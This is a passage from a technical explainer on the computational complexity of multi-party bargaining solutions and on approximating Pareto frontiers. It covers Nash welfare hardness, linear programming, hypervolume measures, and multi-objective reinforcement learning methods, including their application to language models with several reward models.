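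The Nash solution is hard even to approximate. As in Fan and colleagues' reduction, a deterministic policy that assigns one item in each state solves the problem of dividing indivisible items. Research on that problem measures Nash welfare by the geometric mean, the $n$-th root of the product of the gains. For years the best efficient algorithm guaranteed $e^{-1/e}$, or about 69%, of the maximum when a bundle is worth the sum of its items. In July 2026 *A Better-than-$e^{1/e}$ Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (2026) improved this by only about $10^{-80}$, according to *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026). With ten parties, a geometric mean at 69% of its maximum corresponds to a product about 40 times smaller than the maximum product.

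Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of 1.069 of the maximum. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) raised this factor to about 1.0761, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It states that telling puzzles in which almost all constraints can be satisfied from those in which almost none can is NP-hard. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, formalized in Lean. Viswanathan's bound therefore now needs only the assumption that P and NP differ. Under that assumption, the best guarantee an efficient algorithm can achieve lies somewhere between 69% and about 93% of the maximum, but its exact value is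 unknown.

The problem is harder when the items interact. If extra items are worth less to a party the more it already has, and the parties have unequal weights, the best guarantee that *Easier, but Not Easy* lists is about 28%. If items are worth more together than apart, *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) proves that even approximation is NP-hard. Such combinations are common in policies. For example, a bus lane is worth more to a district that also gets buses. The egalitarian rule is also NP-hard to compute, even in the contracts example.

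### Short descriptions of huge models

All the efficient methods take time that grows with the number of states, but a description in PRISM's modelling language can be far shorter than a list of the states. For example, suppose a policy sets $n$ switches one by one, a clause is then drawn at random from a list, and the policy earns 1 if the switches satisfy the clause. Each clause has the form "switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". The switches have $2^n$ joint settings, but the description is only as long as the list of clauses.

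A policy can average exactly 1 only if some setting satisfies every clause. Deciding whether one exists is 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. Planning from short descriptions is therefore NP-hard even with one party and with lotteries allowed, and an oracle does not help because the task it would perform is itself NP-hard. If runs can last for exponentially many steps, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it can exist even if P = NP.

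Until October 2026, researchers could make a stronger statement about the switches by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which said that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes about

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. The strong version of the hypothesis, SETH, fails too. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, also formalized in Lean.

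Lower bounds that assumed ETH or SETH are no longer supported, though Fortnow points out that they may still be true. Results that assume only that P and NP differ are unaffected. The new algorithm gives no faster method for Subset Sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given target. The partition problem is a special case of Subset Sum. The best known methods for Subset Sum still take about $2^{n/2}$ steps.

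The refutation has no practical use for planning either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search method that practical SAT solvers use.

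### Strongly polynomial linear programming

A second result, from November 2026, concerns linear programs, the easy side of the problem. Since the ellipsoid method, researchers have known how to solve them in *weakly* polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations can then grow with the number of bits needed to write down the data. Entering a collision probability as 0.0013748 instead of 0.001 could therefore increase the number of operations, even though the variables and constraints stay the same. In a *strongly* polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on how many variables and constraints the program has.

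In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still described the general case as an open question. Éva Tardos had solved the problem in the 1980s for programs whose constraint coefficients are small, but her result does not cover transition probabilities with many digits. The mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released an algorithm for all linear programs on 24 November.

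In theory, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions now have strongly polynomial algorithms for any explicitly listed model, including the lexicographic passes. This result does not extend to the Nash solution for three or more parties, because that solution can include irrational numbers such as $1/\sqrt{3}$. Adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing fractions can never produce such a number, so the amount of computation must still depend on the precision the parties want.

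In practice the result probably changes little for these computations. Most solvers round every number to about 16 digits, so the number of digits in the input rarely slows them down. The usual obstacle is the number of states, which the new algorithm does not reduce.

OpenAI also released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that day, which matters for the simplex method that many solvers use. The textbook version of the method moves from corner to corner along the edges of a polyhedron, and the disproof shows that even the shortest such path can grow faster than any polynomial in the polyhedron's size. However, Huiberts notes that the smallest polyhedron in the construction has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. Real solvers also shift the constraints slightly as they run, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time.

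## Approximating the whole frontier within a stated error

Some parties need the whole frontier rather than one bargaining solution, because they have not agreed on a rule or want to see the trade-offs first. Diakonikolas (2011), in *Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems*, gives the example of radiotherapy, where a physician compares several treatment plans and picks the best balance between treating the tumour and sparing healthy organs. The physician may be unable to express that judgement as a formula beforehand. If the parties disagree only about which welfare function to choose from one family, the small portfolio that Kim and colleagues compute is enough.

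The exact frontier can have too many corners to list, so the usual aim is a shorter list with a known error. An **approximate Pareto set** with error $\varepsilon$ is a finite set of policies such that, for every achievable value vector $v$, some policy $\pi$ in the set satisfies

$$V_i(\pi) \ge \frac{v_i}{1+\varepsilon} \quad \text{for all } i$$

One policy must come close for all the parties at once. If (55, 22) is achievable and the error is 10%, the list must include a policy that gives at least 50 to the first party and 20 to the second.

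The parties should keep their limits out of this approximation. If the probability of avoiding a collision were one of the scores, a policy that avoids collisions with probability 0.91 would count as a match for one that avoids them with probability 0.999. The computer should first discard the policies that break a limit, then approximate the frontier of the rest.

### Why a short list exists

Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2000), in *On the Approximability of Trade-offs and Optimal Access of Web Sources*, proved that for a fixed number of parties there is always an approximate Pareto set of polynomial size. The proof assumes positive scores and uses a grid. The following version is slightly sharper.

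1. Divide the range of each party's score, except the last party's, into intervals whose upper end is $1+\varepsilon$ times the lower end.
2. Group the policies into cells, so that two policies share a cell if their scores fall in the same interval for each of these parties.
3. From each cell that contains a policy, keep the one with the highest score for the last party.

Any policy then shares a cell with a listed policy. The listed policy is at least as good for the last party and within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ for every other party.

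If the highest possible score is $R$ times the lowest, each range needs $\ln R / \ln(1+\varepsilon)$ intervals, rounded up. For $R = 1{,}000$ and an error of 10%, each range needs 73 intervals, so with $n$ parties there are $73^{n-1}$ cells.

| Parties | Cells at 10% error | Cells at 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73 | 695 |
| 5 | 28 million | $2.3 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 10 | $5.9 \times 10^{16}$ | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |

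These are upper bounds, and many cells may be empty. The size is polynomial because it depends on $R$ only through $\log R$. If the scores are fractions whose numerators and denominators have at most $k$ bits, they lie between $2^{-k}$ and $2^k$, and each range needs at most about $2k/\varepsilon$ intervals. Diakonikolas notes that exponential growth in the number of parties is unavoidable in general, so large groups need other methods.

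### When a computer can find the list

The proof shows that a list exists but gives no way to find the policies on it. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that an efficient algorithm for finding them exists exactly when a computer can efficiently answer the **gap question**. Given a target $b_i$ for each party and a tolerance $\delta$, the computer must either return a policy that meets every target or correctly report that no policy beats every target by a factor of $1+\delta$. If some policy meets every target but none beats them all by that factor, either answer is acceptable.

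To build the list from such answers, we choose $\delta$ so that $(1+\delta)^2 \le 1+\varepsilon$, which makes $\delta$ about 4.9% for an error of 10%. We then lay out a grid whose points are spaced by a factor of $1+\delta$ in each party's score, ask the gap question at each point, and keep the policies returned. For any achievable $v$, some grid point $b$ is below $v$ by a factor between $1+\delta$ and $(1+\delta)^2$ in every score. Since $v$ beats $b$ by a factor of at least $1+\delta$, the computer must return a policy at $b$, and that policy is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of $v$. Conversely, anyone who has an approximate Pareto set with error $\delta$ can answer the gap question by checking whether a policy in the set meets the targets.

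When the parties accept lotteries, a linear program solves the gap question exactly. Etessami and colleagues used this to compute approximate frontiers of Markov decision processes in time polynomial in the size of the model and $1/\varepsilon$. With two parties, 73 linear programs can replace the full grid, which would have about 21,000 points in the example above. Each program maximizes the second party's score while keeping the first party's score at or above a threshold, and each threshold is 10% above the last.

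The gap question can also be easy when the exact question is NP-hard, as with dividing contracts between districts A and B without lotteries. For $N$ contracts, the program can measure district $i$'s values in units of $\delta b_i/N$ and round them down to whole units. Rounding loses less than one unit per contract, so less than $\delta b_i$ in total. With 20 contracts and a tolerance of 10%, each target is 200 units. The program goes through the contracts one by one and records the highest total B can have for each total for A up to 200.

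In other problems, even the approximate frontier is hard to compute. Suppose two parties must close roads to stop all traffic from getting from a motorway to a school, and each closure costs them different amounts. Minimizing one party's cost, or any weighted sum of the two costs, is the minimum-cut problem, which computers solve efficiently. But Papadimitriou and Yannakakis prove that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can approximate the frontier for both parties in time polynomial in the size of the network and $1/\varepsilon$.

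The grid proof produces a list that is exact for one party, and that party might want to insist on such a list. *Approximating Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) shows that being able to answer the gap question efficiently is not enough, in general, to compute one.

### Using lotteries to shorten the list

A list can be much shorter if the parties may use lotteries over its entries. In the delivery example, three entries (Fast, Balanced and Careful) and the lotteries over them give the whole frontier with no error. Without lotteries, the parties would need eight entries to cover it to within 10%.

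Diakonikolas and Mihalis Yannakakis call a set an **$\varepsilon$-convex Pareto set** if the lotteries over it match every achievable value vector to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. For a fixed number of parties, a computer can find such a set efficiently exactly when it can at least approximately maximize weighted sums efficiently. The road-closure problem meets this condition, so it becomes tractable once the parties accept lotteries.

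The proof starts with outcomes in which all the parties' scores are within a factor of 2 of each other. Small changes in the weights hardly change the weighted sum for these outcomes, so it is enough to try weights in which the largest is 1 and the others are multiples of a small step. For two parties and an error of 10%, a step of 1/22 is small enough. To find outcomes with more unequal scores, the program multiplies the parties' scores by powers of 2 until they are within a factor of 2 of each other, then uses the same weights.

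This method fixes all its weights in advance, whereas the weight-refinement method in PRISM chooses them as it goes and usually needs fewer solves. For two parties and a frontier with $N$ corners, Diakonikolas cites a bound of $2N-1$ solves to compute the frontier exactly, which gives the five solves in the delivery example.

### Policies that weighted sums miss

Weighted sums can miss good compromises if the parties refuse lotteries. Suppose two districts must choose one of three sites for a hospital, and both score 0 if they fail to agree.

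| Site | District A | District B | Sum with weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Centre | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| South | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |

All three sites are Pareto-optimal. With weights that add up to 1, Centre's weighted sum is always 5, while the better of North and South always scores at least 5.5, so a search by weighted sums would miss Centre whatever the weights. Yet all three bargaining rules select Centre, because it has the largest product of gains and the largest minimum gain, and it is the only site that gives both districts the same share of their best gain.

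A policy is **supported** if it maximizes some weighted sum and **unsupported** otherwise. A program can use thresholds to find unsupported policies. For example, if it requires a score of at least 5 for A and maximizes B's score, it finds Centre.

How much the parties lose by ignoring unsupported policies depends on whether the scores are costs or benefits. For two costs, *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) shows that for every policy, some supported policy is no higher on one cost and at most twice as high on the other. There is no such bound for benefits. If North gave B only 0.01 and South gave A only 0.01, Centre would still be unsupported, and each alternative would give one district 1/500 of what it gets from Centre.

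### How the error affects the bargaining solution

An **additive** error $\Delta$ lets each score fall short by up to a fixed amount, so the condition becomes $V_i(\pi) \ge v_i - \Delta$. *Approximating Pareto Sum via Bounded Monotone Min-Plus Convolution* (2026) uses this kind of error when it combines two frontiers into one by adding their points. An additive error of 10 is 1% of a score of 1,000 but half of a score of 20, while a multiplicative error of 10% allows a loss of 91 on the first score and 1.8 on the second. Additive error works with zero and negative scores, but its meaning depends on the units, whereas that of multiplicative error depends on where zero is and not on the units.

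The choice of zero point matters because bargaining rules use each party's gain over its disagreement score, not the score itself. If a party scores 50 under the best compromise and the list is accurate to within 1%, the party may lose about 0.5. That is 5% of its gain if its disagreement score is 40, but more than its whole gain if that score is 49.6.

The computer should therefore subtract the disagreement point first and approximate the frontier of gains. The table shows what the best policy on the list then guarantees with $n$ parties. The guarantee for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule assumes that the computer has found each party's best gain $m_i$ exactly. It also assumes that the computer picks the policy whose smallest share is largest, since a finite list rarely contains a policy with exactly equal shares.

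| Rule | Gains within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ | Gains within $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Product at least the best divided by $(1+\varepsilon)^n$ | No useful guarantee if a party's gain is $\Delta$ or less |
| Egalitarian | Smallest gain at least the best divided by $1+\varepsilon$ | Smallest gain at least the best minus $\Delta$ |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Smallest share at least the best divided by $1+\varepsilon$ | Smallest share at least the best minus $\Delta / \min_i m_i$ |

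Multiplicative error suits the Nash rule, and additive error is safe for the egalitarian rule. With a multiplicative error of 10%, each party's gain in the matching policy falls by at most 9.1%, but the Nash product can fall by 17% for two parties and by 61% for ten.

A policy with a nearly optimal product can still be far from the true solution. In the delivery example, the best product is 24, at Balanced. A 10% error allows a product as low as 19.8, and policies on the frontier with at least that product give the residents from 2.7 to 4.5. Residents who would have received 4 may care a great deal about that difference. The parties can reduce it by using the list to choose a rule and then computing that rule's solution directly.

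### Small gains and the newest size bounds

When the grid approximates gains, the number of cells has no upper limit. The number grows with the ratio $R$ between the largest and smallest gain, which also has no upper limit because gains can be arbitrarily close to zero.

*Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (Compton, Lugosi and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on $R$ for convex sets, such as the set of outcomes of lotteries over policies. The basic idea is to pick one of the parties' favourite policies at random, with equal probability. Each party then gets at least $1/n$ of its best gain on average. Mixing a 2% chance of this lottery into any policy reduces no party's gain by more than 2%, and it gives every party at least $0.02/n$ of its best gain. The grid only has to cover gains from that level up to the best gain, which is $50n$ times larger. For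 two parties and a total error of 10%, 62 entries are enough, however small some of the gains are.

Compton and colleagues also prove a stronger bound, in which each extra party multiplies the list's size by a factor that depends only on the error. For ten parties and a 10% error, one version gives a size below $10^{14}$, compared with $5.9 \times 10^{16}$ cells in the earlier grid. For two parties, the same formula gives more than 14,000, far worse than 62. The proof of this version shows that a suitable list exists without constructing it, but another of their proofs does give a construction.

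Compton and colleagues were studying a geometric problem that arose in estimating probability distributions. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 identified it in August 2025 as essentially the problem Papadimitriou and Yannakakis had studied, and this connection led to the new bounds for frontiers.

### Finding the shortest list

A polynomial number of policies can still be too many for people to read. *Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (Diakonikolas and Yannakakis, 2008) studies how close an efficient algorithm can come to the shortest possible list. For two parties, earlier work showed that an algorithm with only a gap routine can find a list at most three times as long as the shortest, and that no smaller factor is possible in general. If the algorithm can also approximately maximize one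 party's score subject to a threshold for the other, the factor falls to 2. Doing better is NP-hard even for choosing a route by cost and delay.

With three parties, an algorithm with only a gap routine can't guarantee any constant factor at the same error. If the parties allow even a slightly larger error, it can again guarantee a constant factor, though a large one.

The parties may instead fix the length of the list and ask for the smallest error. For two parties, an efficient algorithm can get as close to the smallest error as they like. For three, the known guarantee is that the algorithm's error factor (one plus the error) is at most the ninth power of the best possible factor. If the best list of that length had an error of 1%, the algorithm's list would have an error of at most 9.4%. If the best error were 10%, the guarantee would allow an error of up to 136%, which is too weak to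 be much use.

Lotteries also help here. For two parties and a Markov decision process, Diakonikolas shows how to find the smallest $\varepsilon$-convex Pareto set using an exact solver for weighted sums. With an approximate solver, *Succinct approximate convex Pareto curves* (2008) guarantees a set at most three times as large as the smallest, or six times if the underlying problem is discrete.

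Newer algorithms cover more kinds of problem but don't settle how short the list of policies can be. *An Adaptive Algorithm for the Approximation of General Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2026) can handle stricter definitions of improvement, such as a rule the parties might agree on that one point for A never justifies a loss of more than five points for B. It leaves open how to keep such lists close to the shortest possible length, and notes that many existing algorithms return far more policies than necessary. *Approximate Pareto Frontiers for Submodular Utility and Cost Tradeoffs* (2026) allows a different error factor for each objective, which would let parties demand more accuracy on the objectives that matter most to them. For problems in which each score is a sum over many random outcomes, *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing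 and Randomization* (2026) guarantees a constant-factor approximation, which is much weaker than an error the parties can choose.

### Hypervolume

Researchers often judge a list by its **hypervolume** instead of its error. They choose a reference point that is worse than every policy of interest, such as the disagreement point, and measure the volume of the region between that point and the policies on the list. For two parties, this is the area covered by rectangles that stretch from the reference point to each policy. Hypervolume is convenient for comparing two lists when nobody knows the true frontier.

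A list can have a high hypervolume and still be far from some achievable outcomes. In the delivery example, with (0, 0) as the reference point, Balanced covers an area of $6 \times 4 = 24$. Fast and Careful cover no area, because each gives one side a score of 0. Deleting both leaves the hypervolume at 24 but lowers the operator's best available score from 10 to 6. It also lowers the smallest gain in the egalitarian solution from 4.5 to 4, because that solution needs a lottery between Balanced and Careful.

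The result also depends on the reference point. Moving it to (−1, −1) raises the hypervolume of the full list to 41, and deleting Fast then lowers it to 37. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) uses axioms to assess quality measures for choosing a few representatives from a longer list. Parties who need a guarantee should ask for the error $\varepsilon$ or $\Delta$ as well as any hypervolume score.

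## Generating candidate policies by learning, and testing what they leave out

Some models can be simulated but have too many states for a linear program or an exact model checker. For example, a traffic simulator can run a day of deliveries from any starting position, but its positions, speeds and signals combine in too many ways to list. Multi-objective reinforcement learning improves policies by trial and error in such a simulator, which returns one reward per party after each action. This produces a set of policies that the parties can choose from or combine in lotteries.

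A verifier can check every policy on the menu, but this doesn't rule out a better compromise that the menu omits. Most learning methods don't rule that out either.

### One run for each weighting

The simplest method runs ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the parties' rewards and repeats this with other weights. Starting from nothing each time is wasteful. Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, reuse earlier policies instead. For each stored policy $\pi$, the program keeps an estimate $q_i^\pi(s,a)$ of the reward that party $i$ can expect if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Given new weights $w$, it can immediately build a combined policy that takes the action

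$$\arg\max_a \, \max_\pi \, \sum_i w_i \, q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

If the estimates are exact, this policy does at least as well at the new weights as any stored policy. Their algorithm, GPI-LS, uses it to decide where to train next:

1. Find the corner weights. These are the weights at which the best policy on the menu changes, plus the weights that count only one party.
2. At each corner weight where training is unfinished, estimate how far the combined policy beats the best single policy on the menu. Choose the weight with the largest improvement.
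3. Train a policy for that weight, starting from the best stored one. Add it to the menu and delete any policy that is no longer best for some weighting.
4. Stop when training has finished at every corner weight.

On the delivery example, this would visit the same five weightings as PRISM's refinement method. If every run finds an optimal policy, the loop ends after finitely many runs with a menu that contains an optimal policy for every weighting. If some runs don't, the menu's error is still bounded. The loop needs at least one run per corner weight, and the number of corner weights can grow very quickly with the number of parties.

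### One network for all weightings

A single neural network can also learn all the weightings at once by taking the weights as an input. Let $Q(s,a,w)$ be its estimate of the weighted reward still to come. After a step with rewards $r$ that leads to state $s'$, training moves the estimate towards

$$w \cdot r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',w)$$

The program stores $r$ as a list with one entry per party, so it can reuse the same step to train for any weights. After training, switching to another weighting takes almost no computation, but the network is not guaranteed to perform well at every weighting.

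Lotteries and randomized policies raise a further problem, which Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) analyse in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. The achievable value vectors form a convex set, so weighted sums can in principle reach the whole frontier, but almost every choice of weights leads to a corner. In the delivery example, the learner returns Fast, Balanced or Careful unless the operator's weight is exactly 0.25 or 0.5, which produces a tie.

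The CAPQL algorithm breaks these ties by adding a bonus to every party's reward when the policy randomizes its actions. The bonus is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, such as their entropy, so the best value vector moves smoothly as the weights change. The bonus also pulls the solution slightly away from the optimum for the original rewards. Parties who accept a lottery drawn at the start don't need the bonus, because they can randomize among the corners.

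A popular shortcut, hindsight relabelling, can easily make a single network lose part of the frontier. When a policy is asked for one trade-off but achieves another, the program relabels the stored experience as if the parties had asked for the trade-off it achieved. *Hindsight Preference Replay* reported in January 2026 that this raised CAPQL's hypervolume on most of six simulated robot tasks. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, then tested relabelling in 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and found that it clearly harmed results in 19 and improved them in one.

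The two studies disagree about CAPQL on the walking robot Walker2d, where *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a reliable gain and Bonin and colleagues found substantial harm. They trained for different lengths of time and used different main measures, so both results may be right. The later study covers more algorithms and identifies a mechanism for the harm. When a hopping robot falls over after a few steps, it produces some accidental trade-off between speed and energy. Relabelling records that trade-off as the intended one, so after many such falls the network has trained on only a narrow range of weights.

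Bonin and colleagues count a weighting as abandoned if the relabelled system achieves less than 90% of what the ordinary system achieves on that weighting. In the cases where relabelling did harm, it led to 69% of weightings being abandoned on average. Mixing 25% of the achieved trade-off with 75% of the requested one cut this to 6% and repaired 16 of the 19 cases. On one hopping task, relabelling half the stored steps did no harm, but relabelling all of them lowered the score by about 3.5 standard deviations. All these tasks had only two or three objectives.

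### Populations and Pareto tracking

Population methods keep many policies at once. In each generation they select some policies, train each in a chosen direction, and keep the results that no other policy dominates. *PA2D-MORL* (2026), for example, fine-tunes the policies around the larger gaps in the current frontier. These methods can produce hundreds of policies, but they need a lot of simulation.

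Zhao, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL*, instead move along the frontier from one policy to the next. Their program first trains one policy for each party alone. From each of these, it takes some steps that improve every score except that party's, then further steps that improve all the scores, and stores the policy it reaches. It repeats this to trace a path, then trains a new policy inside the largest gap and tracks outwards from there.

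To find a direction that improves every score, the program computes the gradient $\nabla J_i$ of each party's score, which is the direction in which small changes to the policy raise that score fastest. It then solves

$$\min_{\alpha} \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i \nabla J_i \Big\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0, \ \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If the minimum is above zero, the combined gradient improves every score. If it is zero, the policy is **Pareto-stationary**, meaning that no small change improves every score to first order. Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-stationary, but so are some poor policies stuck at a local optimum. Zhao and colleagues prove that tracking converges quickly to the neighbourhood of Pareto-stationary policies, but their evidence that it covers the whole frontier is experimental. The guarantee in *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic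 Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* also concerns Pareto-stationary policies.

The table compares tracking with the best of three population methods on simulated robots. It gives hypervolume as a percentage of the population method's, with millions of simulated steps in brackets. The underlying learning algorithms are PPO and TD7, which is newer and reuses stored experience.

| Task | Objectives | Population, PPO | Tracking, PPO | Tracking, TD7 |
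|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2 | 100% (41.9) | 105% (17.6) | 156% (11.2) |
| HalfCheetah | 2 | 100% (41.9) | 100% (13.5) | 114% (5.0) |
| Hopper | 2 | 100% (85.2) | 106% (27.0) | 116% (19.2) |
| Swimmer | 2 | 100% (21.0) | 99% (5.5) | 101% (3.8) |
| Hopper | 3 | 100% (135.2) | 99% (55.7) | 126% (39.0) |

When the learning algorithm is the same, tracking mainly reduces the amount of simulation needed. Most of the improvement in quality comes from TD7. On a four-legged robot, tracking with PPO reached only 46% of the hypervolume of the best population method.

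Tracking also worked with more objectives. On a six-objective task, it used about 67,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for GPI-LS, and achieved 41% more hypervolume. On a nine-objective task, GPI-LS had not finished after 100 hours, and tracking outperformed the remaining population method by 4% with a quarter of the steps.

### Learning from recorded data

ARIA's call asked for offline methods, which suit systems that have no good simulator and are dangerous to experiment on. Only one of three learning papers that the call cites uses an offline method. The other two methods, CAPQL and the meta-learning method of Chen and colleagues (2019), learn by interacting with their environment. The meta-learning method trains one adaptable policy and then tunes it briefly for each weighting.

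Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) present the offline method in *MODULI*. They train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce sequences of future states for given weights on the objectives and target rewards. A second network predicts the actions that lead from each state to the next. An extra component learns how behaviour changes with the weights and extrapolates to weights missing from the data.

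To test this, Yuan and colleagues deleted parts of a dataset of robot trajectories. With gaps in the middle of the Walker2d data, their method's error inside the gaps was less than a quarter of that of the best earlier method they tested, but its hypervolume was only 1% higher, so hypervolume barely reflected the improvement. Extending the frontier beyond the data was harder. When they removed both ends of the Hopper data, their method's error in the missing regions was 77% larger than the earlier method's. They measured these errors against a learned prediction of the best achievable scores, so the errors are estimates.

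### Language models with several reward models

The same methods apply to language models when each party has its own reward model, a network that scores answers by that party's standards. Training usually maximizes the weighted score minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. If $r_i(x,y)$ is party $i$'s score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the ideal result is

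$$\pi_w(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} \sum_i w_i \, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

The penalty has the same smoothing effect as CAPQL's bonus, so small changes in the weights give small changes in the answers. But it also keeps every candidate policy close to the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of answer with probability one in a million, and the weighted score of that answer is $5\beta$ higher than that of any other. Training multiplies its odds by $e^5$, or about 148, which only raises its probability to roughly one in 7,000. A compromise that the starting model almost never produces can therefore be missing at every weighting.

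According to Kim and colleagues, most work on combining reward models fixes one welfare function, such as the Nash or egalitarian one, and trains a single policy. This doesn't produce a menu of policies to choose from. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the true Pareto set as intractable and approximates it with a finite set of policies that don't dominate each other.

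### What a gap in the menu costs

Suppose a learner on the delivery problem finds Fast, at (10, 0), and Careful, at (0, 6), but misses Balanced, at (6, 4). A lottery that picks Fast with probability $p$ gives the operator $10p$ and the residents $6(1-p)$. The two payoffs are equal at $p = 0.375$, so the best egalitarian lottery gives each side 3.75, compared with 4.5 from the full menu. The table shows what each bargaining rule selects from the full menu and from menus with one policy missing.

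| Menu | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three policies | (4.5, 4.5) | (6, 4) | (6.25, 3.75) |
| Balanced missing | (3.75, 3.75) | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
| Careful missing | (6, 4) | (6, 4) | (7.14, 2.86) |
| Fast missing | (4.5, 4.5) | (6, 4) | (4.5, 4.5) |

Without Balanced, both sides lose under every rule. Without Careful, the operator gains at the residents' expense under two of the three rules.

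Common benchmark scores can miss losses of this kind. Expected utility, for example, is the best weighted score on the menu, averaged over all weights. Removing Balanced lowers it by only 2%, from 6.25 to 6.125, but lowers each side's egalitarian gain by 17%. Most weights favour one of the extreme policies, while bargaining rules tend to select from the middle. Sparsity, which measures the distance between neighbouring policies on the frontier, is even less reliable alone. *LEMUR* (2026) points out that a frontier that has collapsed to a single policy gets a good sparsity score.

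### Tests for missing value vectors

**A relaxed model** gives an upper bound on what any policy could achieve. For example, an analyst can let an imaginary planner see each day's traffic in advance. This planner does at least as well as any real policy because it can ignore the extra information. The analyst samples many days, finds the best weighted score for each, and averages the results to estimate the upper bound, with a margin of error.

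Suppose the bound is 5 at weights (0.375, 0.625). Fast and Careful both score 3.75 there, so the menu may be missing up to 1.25 points. The true best score at these weights is 4.75, and the other 0.25 comes from the planner's unfair advantage. A large gap therefore shows where to search but does not prove that a policy is missing. The bound also limits the egalitarian bargaining solution, which can't give both sides more than 5 because the smallest gain can't exceed a weighted average of the gains.

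**Probing** means training another policy where the menu is weakest. Alegre and colleagues use a theorem that the largest loss always occurs at a corner weight. Between neighbouring corner weights, a single policy on the menu is best, so the menu's score is a straight line. The best achievable score is the maximum of many straight lines, so it can only curve upwards. The loss is the difference between the two scores, so it is largest at one of the ends. For Fast and Careful, the only corner weight besides the extremes is (0.375, 0.625), and one successful run there finds Balanced.

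Parties who disagree only about the welfare function can test policies across a family of functions instead. Kim and colleagues do this with a heuristic that repeatedly adds a policy where the current ones seem weakest. In a disaster-relief simulation, the heuristic used five optimizations to produce a set of policies. For every function they checked, the set included a policy that achieved at least 92% of the best available welfare. Their other method, which comes with a guarantee, reached 100% but needed 62 optimizations. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also train a set of fair policies, because a single policy trained for one user's preferences does not carry over to other users.

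Probing with weights can't find unsupported policies, such as the central hospital site, so parties who refuse lotteries need thresholds. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm, IPRO, that repeatedly has a learner search for a policy that beats a given point for every party. If the learner finds a Pareto-optimal policy, the algorithm rules out anything better than that policy for every party, since nothing there can be achieved. If the learner fails, the algorithm rules out everything better than the given point for every party. At every stage, it can compute the largest possible distance from an undiscovered Pareto-optimal policy to the nearest one on the menu.

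For Fast and Careful, the algorithm starts with a box that extends to (10, 6), where both sides get their best score. That corner is 6 points from Fast on the residents' score, so the menu could fall short of a missing policy by up to 6 points. Asking for a policy that beats (0, 0) for both sides finds Balanced and lowers this bound to 4. Requests for policies that beat (6, 0) and (0, 4) then fail, which shows that the menu is complete.

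These bounds hold only if the learner never misses a policy that exists, which can't be guaranteed with a neural network. IPRO corrects its records when a later policy contradicts an earlier failure, but some mistakes may go undetected. The number of requests can also be large. If each party's range contains $k$ steps of the allowed error, $n$ parties may need up to $k^n - (k-1)^n$ requests. With 10 steps, that is 19 for two parties and 40,951 for five.

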